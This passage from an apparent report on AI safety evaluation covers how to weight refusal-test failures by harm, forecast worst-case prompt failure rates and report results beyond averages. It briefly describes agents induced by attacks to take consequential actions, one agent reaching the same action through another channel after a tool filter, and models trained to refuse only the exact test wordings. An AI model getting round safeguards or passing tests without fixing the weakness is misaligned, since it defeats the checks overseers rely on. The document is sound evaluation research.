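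An evaluator could run this test on category labels. In the earlier example with ten categories, the label alone predicts failing prompts poorly, with an AUC of 0.63, but it may still show where to act. Differences between averages are useful for planning services, although Merlo and colleagues argue that they are the wrong measure of a neighbourhood's influence. A gap of six percentage points among the 22,780 patients in poor neighbourhoods amounts to nearly 1,400 people, whatever its cause.

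### Weighting failures by harm

Failures are not equally harmful, so a measure of risk has to include their severity. Let u be the number of times people send a prompt, p its failure rate and s the average harm of one failure. The expected harm is the sum over all prompts:

Risk = Σ u × p × s

Suppose a model receives a million requests for insults and fails on 1% of them, and each failure does one unit of harm, for a total of 10,000 units. It also receives 10,000 requests about biological weapons and fails on 0.1% of them. If each of those ten failures does 10,000 units of harm, the total is 100,000 units. The biological weapons category then accounts for 91% of the risk, even though it has a tenth of the failure rate and a thousandth of the failures.

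Multiplying a category's average failure rate by its average severity can also misestimate expected harm, because severity varies from prompt to prompt too. Suppose 99% of the requests in a category have a severity of 1 and a failure rate of 1%, while the other 1% have a severity of 1,000. If the severe requests fail 10% of the time, the expected harm per request is about 1.01 units, but the product of the averages is 0.12, which is too low by a factor of eight. If the severe requests fail only 0.01% of the time, perhaps because the developer trained hardest on them, the expected harm is 0.011 and the product is 0.11, which is too high by a factor of ten.

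Harm also depends on what happens after a response fails. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed procedure for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, splits the expected loss from one kind of failure into three factors: the probability of the failure, the probability that it leads to harm after safeguards have acted, and the average severity of that harm. A refusal test measures only the first. R-BED accounts separately for harm that a system does while working as intended. Srivastava has not yet tested whether the procedure improves decisions.

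Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, present an earlier version of the formula, which assumes that harm requires a failure and that more automation does not change how often failures occur. Their main example is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because faulty software traded faster than its staff could stop it. The case illustrates why the second factor matters, but we can't estimate the numbers from it. Srivastava and Sah infer a 98% probability of failure by treating the actual loss as the expected loss, which a single accident doesn't justify.

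Severity is often recorded only as a grade, such as low, moderate or high. Srivastava advises against turning grades into numbers and averaging them, since nobody knows how many moderate harms equal a high one. An evaluator can instead report the share of responses at each grade or worse.

Some developers already grade failures. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, uses four levels, from negligible to high. It reports that models trained to give a safe partial answer, instead of complying or refusing outright, tend to produce less severe content when they fail. The levels combine the severity of the content with the likelihood of real-world harm, so multiplying them by a separate estimate of that likelihood would count it twice.

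Grading episodes by severity can also reveal failures that a pass-or-fail measure misses. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) tested four models as tool-using agents under one family of attacks. Three never took a consequential action. GPT-4o mini had an attack success rate of 48%, so the four-model average would be 12%, which matches none of them. On the paper's severity scale, 70% of GPT-4o mini's episodes reached level 3 or higher. Filtering the available tools cut its attack success rate to zero, but one of 50 episodes still reached level 4 because the agent found another channel for the same action. This episode shows that the filter can fail, but it is little evidence of how often that would happen.

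### How much an error rate reveals about severity

The most detailed study of this question concerns factual errors, not harmful compliance. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) asked each of 21 open models 10,000 questions across eight subjects. (This is Jason Wang, not the Wang who measured noise in evaluations.) Judge models scored each answer in half-point steps from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication), and three human experts checked 519 answers.

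Wang summarized severity with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes. If N is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, then

log₁₀ N = a − b × m

The slope b measures how quickly errors become rarer as they get worse. With a slope of 1, each extra point of severity cuts the number of errors by a factor of ten. With a slope of 0.5, the factor is only about three, so a larger share of errors is serious.

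Differences in error rate left about 64% of the variation in b across the models unexplained. For example, Mistral Medium 3 and Ministral 14B had almost the same error rate (58.5% and 59.3%), but the judges gave a severity of 2.5 or more to 135 of Mistral Medium 3's errors and 231 of Ministral 14B's.

The 64% figure is less reliable than those counts. Wang let the software choose a separate cut-off for each model, so some slopes describe nearly all of a model's errors and others only the worst. Changing the cut-off rule reversed the relationship between slope and model size, so part of the unexplained variation may come from the method. Among the 14 models with a conventional "dense" design, which use all their parameters for every word, those that made more errors also tended to make worse ones (the rank correlation between error rate and slope was −0.84).

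Subject categories did little to help locate severe errors. The average slope differed somewhat between the eight subjects, but the subjects that were worst for one model were largely not the worst for others, with agreement of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mild errors also predicted severe ones poorly. Wang fitted the formula to errors on easy questions and used it to predict the number of severe errors on hard questions. Only four of the 21 predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the true count, and the other 17 were too low.

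### Forecasting the worst prompt at deployment

A test may contain a few thousand prompts, while a deployed model receives millions. Even if both come from the same population, the worst prompt in the larger set will probably be worse than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how much worse, and they distinguish three quantities:

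- **Worst-query risk** is the highest prompt failure rate among n prompts.
- **Behavior frequency** is the share of prompts whose failure rate exceeds a stated threshold.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure when a model answers each of n prompts once.

For 100 random prompts, the aggregate risk is 63% in both category A and category B. The worst-query risk is always 1% in A, but in B there is a 63% chance that it is 100%. The share of prompts that fail more than half the time is zero in A and 1% in B. So the average failure rate determines the aggregate risk, but not the worst-query risk or the share of prompts that usually fail.

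The forecast uses *extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each prompt's failure rate p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above a threshold falls roughly in a straight line as the threshold rises, once the threshold is high enough. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer prompts.

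The line means that −log p, where p is the failure rate, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a failure rate of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Then −log₁₀ p has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Applying the same factor again gives a forecast of 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, for one prompt in 10,000, and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%, for one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts with one draw each would almost certainly show no failures from these prompts.

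To check such forecasts, they had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then measured how likely two Claude models from 2024 and their untuned base versions were to give one particular sentence of harmful instructions. From between 100 and 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten.

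For safety, a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high. The extreme-value forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Even a forecast that gave the exact failure rate exceeded by one prompt in n would be below the worst of n prompts about 63% of the time. Because the extreme-value forecasts were too low much less often than that, the fitted line must often have been too flat, which makes high failure rates look more common than they are. This bias helped here, but the method does not guarantee it.

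Counting only one fixed sentence as a failure is a narrow definition. A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku drew 100 or 500 responses per query and counted any response containing a telltale keyword as a failure. The forecasts of the highest failure rate were off by 17 percentage points on average, but they were right 75% of the time about whether that rate would exceed 50%.

All of this assumes that future prompts come from the same population as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that people may start using it in new ways, but they did not test either case. The largest set of distinct queries they could check against had 100,000 per substance, so a forecast for a billion requests would extrapolate four orders of magnitude beyond it.

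Angell and colleagues tried a related idea with a broader definition of failure, using their importance-sampling estimates of how often a model gives any harmful response. They pooled the rewordings of all their requests (25 each), put a random 30% in a test set and treated the other 70% as future queries. If F is the share of test queries with a failure rate at or below some threshold, the predicted chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is

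1 − Fⁿ

For example, if 1% of the test queries are above the threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 new queries will be above it is about 63%. The predictions closely matched the held-out queries.

But this was an easy test. With a random split, each request had on average seven or eight rewordings in the test set and the rest among the queries treated as future ones. The chance that a given request had none in the test set was about one in 7,500. The result shows that the method can predict how a model will respond to new wordings of familiar requests. Testing whether it can predict responses to new requests would require holding out all the wordings of a request together, as Broadwater and Broadwater did with fine labels. The formula also assumes that queries are independent, but rewordings of the same request are not. And because it uses the observed shares without extrapolating,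 it assigns zero probability to any failure rate above the highest in the test set.

Neither method would work well within individual categories of a typical benchmark. The most specific AIR-Bench labels have about 18 prompts each, so the ten highest scores would cover more than half of a label's prompts and could hardly represent its extremes. An analyst would have to pool prompts from many categories, and the worst category might be unlike the rest.

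### What to report beside an average

There is little official guidance on such reporting. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover safeguard testing or how to interpret results. Keller and colleagues recommend variance decomposition and estimates of item difficulty as context for a score. Princeton University researchers made a similar argument to NIST about AI agents, based on over 500 benchmark runs with 14 frontier models. They called accuracy "necessary but insufficient" and proposed twelve measures of reliability, though they describe their findings as preliminary.

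Reporting a few extra figures would make refusal test results much more informative. The table shows these figures for Qwen's five-draw run on AIR-Bench, calculated from the published counts and the earlier beta-binomial fit.

| What to report | Qwen 2.5 7B on AIR-Bench |
|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 7.5% |
| Prompts and draws per prompt | 5,694 prompts, five draws each |
| 95% interval for similar prompts | 6.9% to 8.1% |
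| Estimated share of prompts that fail over 10% of the time | 14% |
| Estimated share that fail over 50% of the time | just under 7% |
| Severity of the failures | not graded |

The interval accounts for the correlation between draws from the same prompt. Ignoring that correlation would make it about half as wide. The interval does not include judge errors, which may well be larger. Intervals for single categories would be far wider. If prompts vary as much within a category as they do overall, the margin is about 2.4 percentage points for a category with 316 prompts and 10 points for one with 18. A table of 314 category averages without intervals would therefore be mostly noise, and a hierarchical model would have to pool the categories to make it usable.

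The shares of prompts with failure rates above 10% and 50% would distinguish category A from category B. The evaluator should choose thresholds that the number of draws can support. As the AIR-Bench runs showed, five draws are enough to estimate the share of prompts that fail half the time, but not the share that fail once in 1,000. The evaluator should also name the statistical model, because the shares are estimated, not counted directly. A prompt that passes all five draws could still have a failure rate of up to 45%.

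The simplest way to show severity alongside a category average is to report the number of failures at each severity grade. An overall risk figure would also need weights for how often people make each kind of request and how much harm each failure does. Usually only the developer knows how common each request is, and people disagree about how to compare a fraud with a suicide. If evaluators publish the components separately, readers can apply their own weights.

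Most of this takes little extra work. The number of draws is already known, and an interval needs only a short calculation. In the Qwen run, grading severity would have required another judgment on only about 2,100 failed responses out of 28,470. The shares do require repeated draws, which at least doubles the cost of a test that now uses one per prompt. An evaluator can save money by repeating only some of the prompts, or by stopping early on those unlikely to be among the worst, as Jones and colleagues suggest.

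Publishing a failing prompt from category B gives an attacker a method that always works, whereas one from category A gives only a 1% chance per attempt, the same as any other prompt in that category. The prompts that would help a developer most are therefore the most dangerous to release. Publishing the shares carries much less risk, because an attacker who learns that the model always fails on one prompt in 100 still has to find that prompt.

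According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026), NIST's new program keeps its test data from developers so that the data can't leak into training and inflate the scores. But developers need to see some of the failing prompts to fix the weakness behind them, and if they see all of them, they can train the model to refuse those exact wordings and leave the weakness in place. An evaluator could give the developer half of the failing prompts in confidence and keep the other half, along with rewordings of both halves, to check whether the fix works on prompts the developer hasn't seen.
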